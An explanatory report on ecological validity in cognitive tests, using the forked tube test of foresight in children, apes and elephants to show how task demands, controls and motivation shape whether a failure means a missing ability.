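# Ecological validity in cognitive tests: how unnatural tasks can make capable minds look incapable

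## What a cognitive test measures and what ecological validity means

A cognitive test is a task that a researcher gives a person or an animal to learn about a mental ability such as memory, counting or foresight. One much disputed example is the forked tube test. An experimenter drops a ball or a piece of food into the top of a pipe shaped like an upside-down Y, and the subject tries to catch it without knowing which of the two exits it will fall from. The subject can be sure of catching it only by holding a hand under each exit. Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf, psychologists at the University of Queensland, published the test in 2016 as a measure of whether children and apes can prepare for mutually exclusive possibilities (outcomes of which only one can happen). Most four-year-olds passed, but the chimpanzees and orangutans did not.

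The experimenter sees only hands and holes, and has to infer foresight from them. The experimenter may therefore credit a subject with foresight it lacks, or miss foresight it has.

### From hands to foresight

In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's knowledge of a language (competence) from what the speaker actually says, including slips and abandoned sentences (performance). Cognitive scientists now apply the same distinction to abilities in general. Capacity, which corresponds to Chomsky's competence, is what a subject is able to do, and performance is what the subject does on a given test, under that test's conditions. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook on AI systems that act, that a single test result does not prove that a subject has or lacks a capacity. Their example is a child who fails a false-belief test,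 which checks whether she understands that another person can be mistaken, because she did not follow the wording of the question. With the forked tube, the capacity is the ability to see that the ball may come out on either side and to act on that, and the performance is where the subject's hands were when the ball fell.

The task format stands between the two. It is everything about a test except the ability it is meant to measure: apparatus, instructions, required response, reward, time allowed and scoring. *Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare for certain and uncertain future outcomes* (Redshaw, Leamy and colleagues, 2018) reports a version of the tube task run with children of two and a half. The pipe was about 50 centimetres long, with exits about 25 centimetres apart. Each child first watched six drops with hands behind the back, then had twelve tries at catching the ball.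 The experimenter secretly steered the ball with a screw that turned a small platform inside the pipe. A missed ball landed on a ramp and rolled away, and the experimenter promised stickers for catching lots of balls. Nobody mentioned that a child might cover both exits. A hand that only partly covered an exit still counted. Any of these details could be changed without changing the ability being tested. Some have to be changed for elephants, the subjects of *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* (2025), because they have one trunk and no hands.

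An auxiliary demand is something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Redshaw and colleagues considered two for the tube test. A child might fail because they can't hold any two outcomes in mind at once, even two that are both certain to happen, or because they can't coordinate both hands in the way the apparatus requires. Motivation is a third possible demand. A subject that always covers one exit still catches the ball about half the time, which may be enough to satisfy it if the next drop follows within seconds.

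Which demands count as auxiliary depends on the ability the researcher has named. If someone used the same pipe to study two-handed coordination, the need for foresight would become the auxiliary demand. Many disputes about animal minds depend on where this boundary is drawn, because "planning" and "reasoning about possibilities" are loose enough terms for two researchers to draw it in different places. It is not obvious, for example, whether holding two outcomes in mind at once is part of the ability being tested or an auxiliary demand.

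A control condition is a version of the test that removes the need for the ability in question but keeps the other demands. The control for the forked tube is the double tube, which consists of two separate pipes side by side. The experimenter drops two balls at once, one down each pipe. Catching both takes the same posture as covering the fork, with a hand under each exit, but there is no uncertainty about where the balls will come out. If a subject covers both exits of the double tube but only one exit of the fork, clumsy hands are a poor explanation for the failure. The children of two and a half did generally find the double tube easier. If a subject covers only one exit in both tests, failing on the fork shows very little about whether it has the ability.

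Even this control does not fully match the original task. An ape with one hand under the double tube gets food on every drop, so it has less reason to use its second hand than an ape in the original task, which gets food only half the time with one hand. Redshaw and colleagues point this out, and advise anyone who runs the comparison with apes to leave longer gaps between drops, use food the apes especially like, and test them when they are hungry.

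A false negative is a failed test in a subject that has the ability. An example would be an orangutan that foresees both outcomes but fails because it cannot comfortably hold a palm under each of two pipes. A false positive is a passed test in a subject that lacks the ability, and the tube task is more prone to these than it looks. Redshaw and Suddendorf (2024), in *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*, list some simpler ways of passing that they cannot rule out for the children in their own studies. A child might match a hand to each hole without considering what could happen, or might think "maybe left" and "maybe right" separately without grasping that one excludes the other. Redshaw and colleagues also suspected that children who had met the double tube first had learned to put out two hands there and then did the same at the fork out of habit.

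Guarding against false negatives can make false positives more likely, and vice versa. A researcher worried about false negatives will train the subjects until they can all make the required movement, but the training may also teach them the answer. One worried about false positives will forbid training and score only the first trial, and any initial awkwardness then looks like ignorance. Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *Modal reasoning in non-human animals*, disagree with Redshaw and Suddendorf about what chimpanzees can do, but they grant that there is no simple, decisive test of modal reasoning for subjects without language.

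### An old complaint about cats

Critics have often called tests unnatural, and have done so since the first animal laboratories. At the end of the nineteenth century, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pushed a latch, and found that the cats got out faster over repeated trials. His contemporary Wesley Mills objected that a cat in a small enclosure cannot be expected to behave like a cat. Thorndike replied that Mills had identified nothing specific that made the boxes unsuitable and had simply called them unnatural. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), who retell the dispute in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, side with Thorndike on this point, and it is hard to disagree. Mills may well have been right about the cats, but an experimenter can only check a more specific objection, such as that a chimpanzee finds it hard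 to cover two exits at once.

"Ecological validity" is the term that psychologists now use for Mills's complaint. It began with another meaning, and a much more exact one.

### Brunswik's correlation

The psychologist Egon Brunswik used the term "ecological validity" for the correlation, in an organism's environment, between a cue and the thing it signals. In his view, an organism cannot directly perceive how far away a branch is or whether a stranger is friendly, so it relies on cues that usually, but not always, accompany what it needs to know.

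Take a bird looking for ripe berries, with invented numbers. A valley holds 100 berries, of which 50 are ripe. Of the ripe ones, 40 are red and 10 are green; of the unripe ones, 10 are red and 40 are green. The bird sees colour and needs ripeness. For two yes-or-no variables like these, the correlation is the product of the two counts where cue and fact agree, minus the product of the two where they disagree, divided by the square root of the product of the four totals:

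(40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 1500 / 2500 = 0.6

In the next valley, 30 of the ripe berries and 20 of the unripe ones are red, so the same formula gives redness an ecological validity of 0.2, compared with 0.6 in the first valley.

The figure describes the bushes and is calculated without data on any bird. Measuring how far a bird relies on colour requires a separate correlation, between the colour of the berries and the bird's choices. Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, was quite happy with this and wrote of psychological research "without a subject". In the original sense, cues have ecological validity, to a greater or lesser degree, in a particular environment, so accusing an experiment of lacking it is almost a category mistake.

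Brunswik used a different term, representative design, for his view of how experiments should be done. He wanted researchers to sample situations from the environment they meant to draw conclusions about, much as they sample people from a population. Standard experiments are instead designed to separate things that normally go together. *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?* describes this standard method, systematic design, as varying one or a few factors while holding the rest constant or letting them vary at random, in the hope of isolating a cause. An experimenter who paints half the berries red at random, whatever their ripeness, reduces the validity of colour to zero and will learn little from the result about how well birds judge berries in the valley.

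Kenneth Hammond, a psychologist at the University of Colorado and a persistent advocate of Brunswik's ideas, argues in *Representative Design* (1998) that researchers may generalise only to the circumstances or objects they have sampled. Psychologists applied this rule strictly to their subjects but ignored it for everything else, which Brunswik called a double standard. Hammond gives the example of the typical 1930s maze, in which one arm always led to food and the other never did. Outside the laboratory, some paths are more likely to lead to food than others, but hardly any are certain. So Brunswik ran rats in a maze where reward was probabilistic, and published the results in 1939. According to Hammond, the leading learning theorists ignored the experiment or denied that probability had any place in psychology.

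It may be impossible to sample situations the way pollsters sample voters, because there is no obvious full list of situations to draw from. Brunswik had an answer for at least one case, the sizes of objects. Sizes in general have no natural range or distribution, since one can measure anything from a crumb to a mountain. But the sizes of the things a particular person attends to, as possible objects of handling or movement, do have a range and distribution, and their logarithms seemed to follow a roughly normal curve. Brunswik conceded that the full programme would take larger research projects than experimental psychology had ever seen, and he expected hybrids of the two designs to become more common. Four decades later, Hammond hoped that recordings would make the work easier, since a researcher can, for example, replay real radar tapes to weather forecasters.

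Researchers must still decide which environment to sample, a harder problem that recordings do not solve. *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?* shows that different choices can lead to different conclusions. For a chimpanzee born in a zoo, the relevant environment could be the forest in which its ancestors evolved or the enclosure, where it sees humans with buckets every day and pipes are familiar.

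### The everyday-life meaning

According to Hammond, someone, he was not sure who, began in the early 1970s to use "ecological validity" loosely to mean the hope that a laboratory result would hold outside the laboratory, and the usage stuck. Ulric Neisser, one of the founders of cognitive psychology, gave the best-known version in 1976. He described the concept as a reminder that an artificial situation may differ from the everyday world in crucial ways, and that the results may then be irrelevant to what psychologists wanted to explain. This is close to Brunswik's idea of representative design. Hammond felt both vindicated and maddened that his colleagues had adopted that idea under the wrong name and without the sampling that gave it content.

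The developmental psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner proposed in 1977 that a study is ecologically valid to the extent that the subjects experience the environment as having the properties the investigator assumes it has. Unusually, a laboratory study can fully meet this definition. An unfamiliar room may work well for studying how small children react to a strange place, but not for studying how they behave at home. The definition also raises the question of whether children understand the forked-tube task as the experimenter does. The experimenter assumes that the child is trying to make sure of catching the ball. If the child instead thinks it is a guessing game, in which the fun is in picking the right hole, using only one hand is sensible.

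In 2001, Mark Schmuckler divided ecological validity into three dimensions: the stimuli; the task, behaviour or response; and the research setting. A test can be natural in one dimension and unnatural in another. For an ape, a falling piece of fruit is a fairly ordinary stimulus, but covering a pair of plastic pipe-ends is not an ordinary response. A single verdict on the whole test would hide which part is unnatural.

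For clinicians, ecological validity concerns whether a patient's test scores indicate how the patient copes at home or in a shop. A 2024 review, *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments*, treats the similarity between the demands of a test and those of daily life as one component, called verisimilitude, and notes that it rests on judgement rather than an empirical indicator. A test can closely resemble shopping without predicting how well someone shops. The word "ecological" is sometimes used even more loosely. Another review, *Mapping ecological paradigms in educational psychology* (2026), found ten studies, 14.1 per cent of its sample, in which it mainly meant relevance to the real world.

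Holleman and colleagues object to this way of talking. They found that researchers attribute ecological validity to stimuli, tasks, settings, results, theories, data and more, usually without defining it and often to dismiss someone else's experiment. They think the usual scales, from artificial to natural and from simple to complex, don't help much, because a stimulus that is simple to a vision scientist may baffle the person looking at it, and no formula exists for combining the scales. They also argue that "the real world" is not one kind of situation. One of their examples is a study of where people look while baking a cake together. The partners seldom looked at each other, and the researchers who ran it admitted that they could not say how much people would do so in any other real-world interaction. Holleman and colleagues suggest calling the subject of such a study "cake-baking attention",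 without referring to the real world.

Their remedy of naming the particular context one cares about seems right. It is less clear whether this requires giving up the term. A word that people have used carelessly can still be useful if its user says what is supposed to match what.

### Two other kinds of validity

Much of the confusion about ecological validity comes from using the term to mean construct validity or external validity, neither of which is the same as being lifelike. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. External validity is how far a finding is likely to hold beyond the people, tasks and conditions that produced it.

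Vision scientists often work with a blurred disc of stripes, known as a Gabor patch, whose contrast, orientation and stripe width they can set exactly. Nobody sees Gabor patches outside a laboratory, and Holleman and colleagues imagine a participant finding them vaguely zebra-like and extremely dull. They are still an excellent measure of the early stages of seeing, because a researcher can lower the contrast, change nothing else, and find the point at which a viewer stops seeing stripes. The construct validity comes from the artificiality. A photograph of real zebras would be more pleasant to look at, but a viewer could recognise the animals from their outline or guess them from the grass.

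Conversely, a lifelike test can measure an ability badly. Redshaw and colleagues mention packing for a hike as an everyday example of preparing for alternatives, with sunscreen in case of sun and an umbrella in case of rain. If a researcher used this as the test, someone who left the umbrella at home might have thought rain too unlikely to justify the weight, or might have had trouble imagining a distant hillside while packing in a bedroom. Someone who packed both might have been following a parent's rule. The forked tube removes most of these other explanations, because the odds are even, using a second hand takes almost no effort, and the event happens in front of the subject a moment later. For a child who can manage the posture, the tube is probably the better measure of the ability, even though it is much less natural than packing for a hike.

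A study can use realistic stimuli and still lack external validity. Hammond's favourite example was research on how accurately people judge one another's character. Researchers would have between fifty and several hundred people judge the same person. Few stimuli are more natural than a human being, but the findings supported no conclusion about judging people in general because only one person had been judged.

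*Ecological Validity, External Validity, and Mundane Realism in Hearing Science* argues that researchers in that field now tacitly equate realism with generalisability. Textbooks do something similar. W. W. Norton's *The Criteria of Sound Research* discusses Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an authority figure told volunteers to hurt another person. It says the experiments had poor external validity in the sense that few people ever face such an order, then adds that the study illuminates why such things have happened and will probably happen again. If it does, the finding generalises very well, even though the experiments did not resemble everyday life.

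### In defence of the artificial

The psychologist Douglas Mook took the argument furthest in his 1983 article "In Defense of External Invalidity". He argued that critics of laboratory work assume experimenters want to predict everyday behaviour from laboratory behaviour, when often they don't. Some experiments test a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory, so the laboratory is the right place to run them. Others aim to show that something can happen at all, however rarely. And when a researcher does want to generalise, an odd setting may strengthen the case, since an effect that appears even there is presumably robust.

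Harry Harlow's experiments with infant monkeys show why an unnatural test can be useful. *Harlow's Classic Studies Revealed the Importance of Maternal Contact*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes how Harlow took infants from their mothers and gave each of them two dummies, one of bare wire and wood and one with a soft covering. The infants clung to the soft dummy even when only the wire one gave milk. A real mother supplies both food and softness, so only an unnatural arrangement could separate the two. The result contradicted the theory that infants love their mothers for the milk, which predicts that they would prefer the wire dummy when it was the only one that gave milk.

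Infant researchers face the same trade-off. They show babies plain animated shapes to test whether the babies understand causation or helping. In *Simplicity and validity in infant research*, Kominsky, Lucca and colleagues defend this practice but take seriously the worry that a baby may not see "helping" in the shapes at all. Mitchell (2012) also cautions that some effects may exist only within particular laboratory designs. Such an effect still shows what can happen, but it may be of little interest to someone who wants to explain what happens outside the laboratory.

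For tests of ability, the defence is strong when an animal succeeds but much weaker when it fails. If an ape reliably covered both exits of a forked pipe, and the experimenter had ruled out ways to succeed without foresight, the ape would have shown foresight, even though apes never meet forked pipes in the forest. But a failure to put out both hands is evidence against foresight only if the ape can use its hands as the task requires, is motivated to succeed and understands the game.

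In this report, ecological validity means how closely a test's setting and demands match those in which the subject normally uses the ability. This definition keeps Thorndike's condition, since anyone who applies it has to name the subject, the ability and the mismatch. A mismatch matters when it adds an auxiliary demand that the particular subject cannot meet or does not care to meet, so low ecological validity is not a fault in itself. The Gabor patch has hardly any ecological validity, but this does not weaken it as a test, because looking at stripes puts no extra burden on a person with working eyes.

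## The forked tube test and the apes that covered one exit

In 2006, ten years before the forked tube test, Beck, Robinson and two colleagues gave children aged three to five a toy mouse, a forked slide and some mats. The mouse could come down either branch, so a careful child would lay a mat at the bottom of both, but fewer than half did. Redshaw and colleagues point out that this result is hard to interpret. The experimenters' long explanation of how the mats would protect the mouse may have confused some children, and an orangutan could not have understood it. The experimenters had also demonstrated the right answer in practice rounds, which may have helped other children pass without understanding. Redshaw and Suddendorf wanted a test with almost no language and no demonstration of how to pass.

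### Six drops to watch and twelve to catch

The 2018 study with children of two and a half reused the original pipes. Each child started with a single straight pipe and kept both hands behind their back while three balls dropped through it and rolled away. The experimenter then showed the child how to put a hand over the exit, and they continued until the child had caught three balls in a row, which usually took three tries. By the time the fork appeared, the child knew that the aim was to catch the ball and had just practised catching it with one hand.

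A funnel inside the forked pipe makes every ball start from the same spot, and a strip of cardboard below the steering platform divides the pipe into two channels. Before each drop, the experimenter either turns the hidden screw or just touches it, so the child can learn little from the gesture. The child watches six balls drop, three from each exit, before the twelve catching trials.

The first of the twelve trials matters most because the child cannot yet have learned from catching or missing a ball at the fork. The later trials show whether a child who covers both exits keeps doing so.

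In the 2016 experiment, most of the four-year-olds put a hand under each exit on the first trial and kept doing so. All the two-year-olds and many of the three-year-olds began by using one hand. Some of these younger children later used both, but many of them then went back to using one.

According to *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?*, none of the three chimpanzees and five orangutans tested covered both exits on the first trial. Two of the chimpanzees and one orangutan did so at least once afterwards. One chimpanzee covered both in 34 of its 84 trials, including 13 in a row, but still went back to covering only one.

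Eight animals is a small sample for a claim about two species. If one ape in five would cover both exits on the first trial, a random sample of eight would contain no such ape about one time in six, and a sample of three chimpanzees would contain none about half the time. The 2016 result is decent evidence that apes don't usually do what most four-year-olds do with this apparatus, but much weaker evidence that no ape would.

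### What the second hand is worth

Six of the twelve balls leave on each side, so a subject that keeps one hand under the same exit throughout catches six. Two hands catch all twelve, barring fumbles. A subject that covers both exits on a proportion *p* of the trials, and guesses on the rest, can expect to catch

(1 + *p*) / 2

of the rewards. This comes to half when *p* is 0 and three-quarters when *p* is 0.5. The second hand is worth half a reward per drop on average, but on any single drop it brings in either a whole reward or nothing.

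A subject who guessed could even catch slightly more than half the balls, because experimenters avoid long runs on one side. In the 2018 order, the ball seldom left by the same exit twice in a row, so a child who always covered the exit that the last ball had *not* used would have caught eight of the twelve. Whether or not any child did this, trying to predict the exit was reasonable, and subjects never got a clear signal that it was the wrong approach. Animals are also slow to drop a habit that sometimes works.

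Redshaw and Suddendorf saw this problem and tried to remove the reward for using one hand. In some trials, the experimenter sent the food out of whichever exit the ape had left open, so an ape that covered only one exit got nothing. Redshaw and colleagues report that the apes still did poorly. This is the best evidence against the idea that they were content with half the food, but it isn't conclusive. An ape trying to predict the exit would see lost food as a wrong guess, and the obvious response would be to try the other side next time. The drops also came very quickly, which left the apes little time to think of anything else.

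### The case that the apes lack the ability

The apes may have failed because they cannot prepare for two outcomes when only one will happen. The test's simplicity is good reason to think so. It has hardly any instructions to misunderstand, and it avoids the complications of packing for a hike, such as unequal odds, a distant scene to imagine and extra weight to carry.

The animals could also physically cover both exits. Redshaw and Suddendorf's group tested five chimpanzees, five orangutans and four monkeys across its experiments. Three of the chimpanzees, one orangutan and one capuchin monkey covered both exits at some point without being shown how, but all five later went back to covering one. Redshaw and Suddendorf take this to mean that these animals never understood why using two hands works, since an animal that understood would have kept doing it.

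The argument is persuasive, particularly for the chimpanzee that caught everything for 13 drops and then stopped. Five of the 14 apes managed the posture, so it is physically possible for them, but it may still be more awkward for an ape than for a child. An ape that can adopt it may abandon it because covering one exit still yields half the food.

In 2017, Suddendorf, Crimston and Redshaw varied the test by replacing the fork with two separate straight pipes. A person dropped the reward into one of them without letting the subject see which. Goodstart's *Is your child more intelligent than a chimpanzee?*, a popular account of the experiment, describes the prize as a ball or a grape. The researchers reasoned that other individuals are among the least predictable things in a social animal's life, so a subject might cope better with uncertainty that plainly came from a person. Four-year-olds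 covered both pipes, while chimpanzees and younger children tended to cover one.

In 2019 the group reported that young children in three diverse cultures also prepared for both outcomes without prompting. This makes it less likely that the children's success depended on how one society raises children, although it bears only indirectly on apes. Then Suddendorf, Watson and colleagues (2020), in *Preparation for certain and uncertain future outcomes in young children*, gave three-year-olds several pipes with two exits. The children tended to cover both exits when something was certain to come out of each, but only one when they could not know which exit it would come from. The same tasks produced no evidence of the ability in spider monkeys, capuchins or baboons, but only four monkeys were tested, so two of the three species were represented by one animal each.

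These results agree with one another, which gives them some weight. But every version required the subject to hold a hand under each of two openings. If apes fail because of that posture, they will fail every time, and we will learn nothing new about the cause by repeating the test. A test that keeps the posture but removes the uncertainty would help.

### Two balls, two pipes

The double tube, a control condition introduced in section 1, does this. Redshaw and colleagues gave it to 32 children with an average age of about 29.5 months. Each child had twelve trials on each apparatus, with half starting on the forked tube and half on the double tube.

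Of the 16 children who began with the fork, 10 never covered both exits and only 2 covered both every time. The same children then moved to the double tube, where 12 covered both exits on every trial and 2 never did. This means that most of them could already make the hand movements and keep two falling balls in mind when they were tested with the fork.

The other 16 children began with the double tube. Half of them covered both exits on every trial, and all of them did so at least once. When they moved on to the fork, all 16 again covered both exits at least once, and over the twelve trials they did about as well as they had on the double tube. But they were less consistent on the fork, where 9 of them went back to covering one exit after having covered two, compared with 1 on the double tube.

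Redshaw and colleagues also considered that the children might just be using one hand for each ball. So half of the children saw two balls drop together in the demonstrations, even at the fork, where both rolled out of the same exit one behind the other. Seeing two balls made no difference. Across both tasks, children who had watched single balls covered two exits in 285 of 384 trials, and those who had watched pairs did so in 261.

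Redshaw and colleagues conclude that children of this age have specific trouble with outcomes that exclude each other. They suggest that these children may lack metarepresentation, the ability to think about one's own thoughts as thoughts. A child with this ability might first picture the ball coming out on the left of the fork, then realise that this picture could be wrong and cover both exits. The double tube requires only a single picture of two balls leaving two holes. If so, children's scores on the fork should correlate with their scores on false-belief tests, which seem to need the same ability, but their scores on the double tube should not.

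The comparison of the first tasks is convincing, and hard to explain by clumsiness. The order effect is harder to interpret. Only 6 of the 16 children who started with the fork ever used two hands on it, while all 16 who started with the double tube did. The fork was the same for both groups, and a few minutes with two pipes can hardly have taught a toddler to reason about mutually exclusive possibilities. The habit that Redshaw and colleagues suspected may explain the difference, if it then wore off. Some of the children who started with the fork may also never have thought of using their second hand, and thinking of it may be a separate demand from understanding why it is needed. TuranKucuk and Kibbe (2024) later found that three-year-olds did about as well as four-year-olds once they had seen both possible actions.

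The relapses could also have another explanation, because the control matches the movement very well but not what the child learns from making it. At the double tube, a child who lowers one hand sees a ball roll away on every drop. At the fork, a child who lowers one hand loses nothing half the time, and a child who keeps both hands up always has one empty hand. The habit of using both hands should therefore last longer at the double tube, whatever the child understands about the future.

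The 2016 experiment had no such control for apes. Lambert and Osvath made the comparison with chimpanzees in *Comparing chimpanzees' preparatory responses to known and unknown future outcomes* (2018) and questioned whether the task was reliable. Other researchers have since changed the task more drastically.

### Twelve elephants and some apple

*Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* describes a forked tube test of eleven female elephants and one male, aged 4 to 58, at the National Elephant Institute in Lampang, Thailand. An elephant can cover both openings only by putting the tip of its trunk to one and curling the rest of the trunk under the other like a scoop. Captive elephants often make this shape when a keeper gives them food or water.

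The elephants first learned to catch food from a straight pipe, which took some of them 5 tries and one 102. The researchers then left out the six demonstration drops that children and apes had watched. Elephants probably rely more on smell than on sight to find food, so a silent demonstration might have meant little to them. Instead, the researchers let each elephant inspect the fork for at least half a minute, rubbed food on both openings, and handed over pieces beneath each. This suited the animals better, but without the demonstration, the first trial could no longer test for insight. The researchers had to look instead for elephants that found the solution within a few trials and then kept using it.

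None did. Eight of the twelve covered both openings at least once, but seven did so only occasionally. The eighth, a 16-year-old elephant called Nammei, first covered both after 205 trials. In her remaining 192 trials alone at the tube, she did it 89 times, with a longest run of 28, and got the food 61.5 per cent of the time. She was the only elephant to beat chance on her own. She already tended to curl her trunk when she covered one side, so she only had to shift it across for the curl to end up under the other opening. The researchers think she most likely learned by trial and error.

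The payoff was worse for the elephants than for the apes. When food fell into the scoop of Nammei's trunk, she held on to it in only 20 of 42 trials. Even if the tip of her trunk never missed, covering both openings would have brought her food about 74 per cent of the time, compared with at most 50 per cent for covering one. The reward was a small piece of apple or sugar cane, for an animal that weighs around 3,000 kilograms and may need 250 kilograms of food a day. An elephant could have understood the fork and decided not to bother covering both openings. The researchers allow for this. They noticed that the elephants switched sides less and less as the sessions went on, which is what one would expect if the elephants had realised that they could not predict the exit and had settled for food half the time, or if they had come to believe that one side was luckier.

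The researchers also tested the elephants in pairs, to see whether two animals would together cover both openings when one did not. Both openings had a trunk under them in 35 per cent of these trials, and one of the elephants ate the food in 60 per cent. That is significantly more than the 50 per cent expected of a single elephant, but a fairer comparison is with two elephants that each pick an opening at random. They would pick different openings half the time and, if they never dropped the food, would get it in 75 per cent of trials. The pairs did worse than this mainly because only one of the two elephants had its trunk in place in about 60 per cent of trials. The food could not be shared, and when Nammei tried to cover both openings herself, her partner pushed her trunk aside in 22 trials. The pairs' results probably reflect whether the elephants were willing to stand next to each other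 at least as much as any planning.

The elephant study found another species that mostly covers one exit, but it adds little evidence that such animals lack foresight. The elephants had to make a harder movement than the apes for a smaller reward, and the study didn't include a double tube to test what they would do when food was certain to fall from both sides.

### How much an ape knows about pipes

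Seed and Dickerson questioned the ape result in *Future thinking*, a commentary in the same 2016 issue of *Current Biology*. They admired the design but asked what exactly the apes and the two-year-olds were missing. To pass on the first trial, a subject has to know that something dropped into a forked pipe may come out at either end. A subject without this knowledge will see no reason to prepare for two outcomes, however good it is at imagining them.

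Earlier experiments gave reason to suspect such a gap. Young children and chimpanzees had watched food disappear into opaque pipes that slanted or bent in an S, each with only one exit. Both groups wrongly expected the food to have fallen straight down, as if the pipe were not there. A subject with the same expectation at the fork should hold its hand directly below the top opening, between the two exits. Redshaw and Suddendorf had looked for this and reported that their subjects did not do it. Seed and Dickerson accepted the point but thought that a weak grasp of how objects move could still explain the failures. An animal might have learned from six drops that food comes out at the exits without knowing what determines which one. It might then look for a pattern, and in a sense it would have been right to, because the experimenter had fixed the exit with the screw before letting go.

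The 2017 version partly answers this objection. Its pipes were straight, so an animal that expected things to fall straight down would have been correct, yet the chimpanzees still tended to cover only one exit. But the 2016 and 2017 experiments included only five chimpanzees in total.

Seed and Dickerson also doubted that a subject's preparations directly show how well it understands possibilities. In an earlier study, apes that were unsure which of two cups held more food had pointed to both at once, one with each hand. And the children with the toy mouse could say where it would have ended up if it had gone the other way, even though most of them had put down only one mat. Redshaw and Suddendorf have since replied that an ape may point to both cups simply because it wants what is in both, without considering how the two possibilities are related.

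They have also objected to how others describe their position. They say they never claimed outright that chimpanzees cannot represent alternative possibilities, and that their 2016 paper acknowledged other reasons why the apes might have failed. In 2020 they went further and proposed that animals may well represent both possibilities but not understand that one rules out the other. If so, an ape at the fork could think of the left exit one moment and the right exit the next, and still cover only one.

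## What happened when the forked tube test was changed

In all of these experiments, an ape had to hold its hands under two pipes to solve the problem. Other researchers have since kept the problem but changed the apparatus, the movement, the food or who else was present, to see whether the failures would disappear.

### Two rewards and one hand

In 2018, Megan Lambert and Mathias Osvath of Lund University gave six chimpanzees the test with two straight pipes, and added trials in which food fell from both pipes every time. These trials served the same purpose as the double tube did for children. According to *Comparing chimpanzees' preparatory responses to known and unknown future outcomes*, two of the six never covered both pipes. The other four typically took at least 17 trials to first cover both, and often went back to covering one. Lambert and Osvath concluded that the test is not valid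 for its purpose.

Redshaw and Suddendorf cite the same experiment in their defence. The chimpanzees covered both pipes on 24.4 per cent of trials when two rewards fell, but on only 3.4 per cent when one did. If posture were the only problem, the two figures should be about the same. Three of the chimpanzees eventually mastered the movement, covering both pipes on at least nine of their last ten two-reward trials. In a later experiment with one reward, the same three did so on only 17 to 58 per cent of trials. Redshaw and Suddendorf conclude that the apes' trouble was "at least partly in their minds and not simply in their hands".

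Each side is right about its half of the data. If chimpanzees leave a pipe uncovered three times out of four when food is certain to fall from it, their failure to cover it when food only might fall is weak evidence that they lack foresight. But something about the one-reward trials did make them do worse, and it may not have been an inability to consider two possible outcomes. Using a second hand gains them only half as much food when there is one reward, so they should learn the movement more slowly by trial and error. However, the two-reward trials shared a weakness with the double tube, in that one hand already guarantees some food. It is unclear which matters more to a chimpanzee.

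The three chimpanzees that mastered the movement scored 17 to 58 per cent, far above the group's 3.4 per cent, so practice probably helped a lot. But they had done far better when food was certain. Either they did not see why the second hand was still useful, or the habit faded because that hand now caught nothing half the time.

### Food that is already in the box

Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2021), in *Chimpanzees consider alternative possibilities*, changed both the kind of uncertainty and the movement required. In the forked tube test, the outcome still seems open when the ape has to act, like the roll of a die that hasn't been thrown. In the new test, the outcome was already settled but hidden, like a die that has landed out of sight. Human adults find this second kind of uncertainty easier to reason about, although children seem to find it harder. The chimpanzees also pulled ropes,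 which comes more naturally to them than holding their palms under pipes.

An experimenter hid a piece of apple in one of two containers, each on its own platform outside the chimpanzee's room. One rope ran through loops on both platforms, and its two ends reached into the room. A chimpanzee that pulled both ends together brought in both platforms. If it pulled only one end, it got only the platform at that end, and the other end slid out of reach. It therefore had to choose whether to pull one end or both before it could look inside the containers, much as an ape at the fork has to place its hands before the food falls.

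In the first experiment, six chimpanzees faced containers that were either see-through or covered. In the second, nine chimpanzees always faced covered containers, but in half of the trials they did not see where the apple went. The chimpanzees in each experiment pulled both ends more often when they did not know where the apple was, though the second result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044).

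Engelmann and colleagues give good reasons to reject some simpler explanations. If the chimpanzees had merely learned that pulling two ends brings more food, they would have kept doing it, but most stopped when the see-through containers came back. If they had expected apple in both containers, finding a piece in the first should have made no difference, but it made them less likely to open the second.

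They conclude that only an animal that represents both possibilities at once would behave this way, which seems too strong. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, point out that an ape may keep both containers within reach just to search them, without picturing the apple in either one until it starts looking. That strategy would not work at the fork, where a hand must be in place when the food falls. The rope task may therefore be easier to pass for reasons unrelated to the movement.

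### Guarding two pieces of food

In *Chimpanzees prepare for alternative possible outcomes*, Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2023) returned to the forked tube and an outcome that was not yet settled, but asked chimpanzees to protect food instead of catching it. Fifteen chimpanzees at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda each faced two tilting platforms with a piece of food on both. A human competitor dropped a stone through a tube above the platforms. If the stone hit a platform that the chimpanzee was not holding steady, the platform tipped towards the human and the food rolled out of the chimpanzee's reach. The stone could hit either platform when the tube was forked, but only one when it was straight. The chimpanzees had already learned how to hold both platforms, and they watched six stones fall through each tube before they had to respond to it.

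They held both platforms on 73 per cent of trials with the forked tube and 49 per cent with the straight one. When they held only one platform under the straight tube, it was usually the right one, and they kept both pieces of food 86 per cent of the time. When they held only one under the fork, they kept both pieces 47 per cent of the time, about what guessing would produce. They did not hold both platforms more often over the 16 trials with each tube, so they probably did not learn to do it gradually.

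Engelmann and colleagues offer several reasons why these chimpanzees did better than the earlier ones. Chimpanzees compete for food every day, and the threat of losing food in front of them may motivate them more than the prospect of gaining some. These chimpanzees also already knew the movement and only had to decide when to use it. If any of this is right, at least some of the earlier failures were false negatives.

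In their 2024 reply, Redshaw and Suddendorf focus on the straight tube, under which the chimpanzees held both platforms 49 per cent of the time. A straight tube endangers only one platform, so an animal gains nothing by holding the other. Holding both is therefore not in itself a sign of foresight, and the evidence for foresight has to come from the difference between the two tubes. That difference was very small on the first trial, when 8 of 16 chimpanzees held both platforms under the fork and 7 of 16 did so under the straight tube. If each animal had had a 73 per cent chance of holding both under the fork from the start, only about one experiment in 25 would produce a count as low as eight. This gives some reason for doubt, but one trial per animal is limited evidence.

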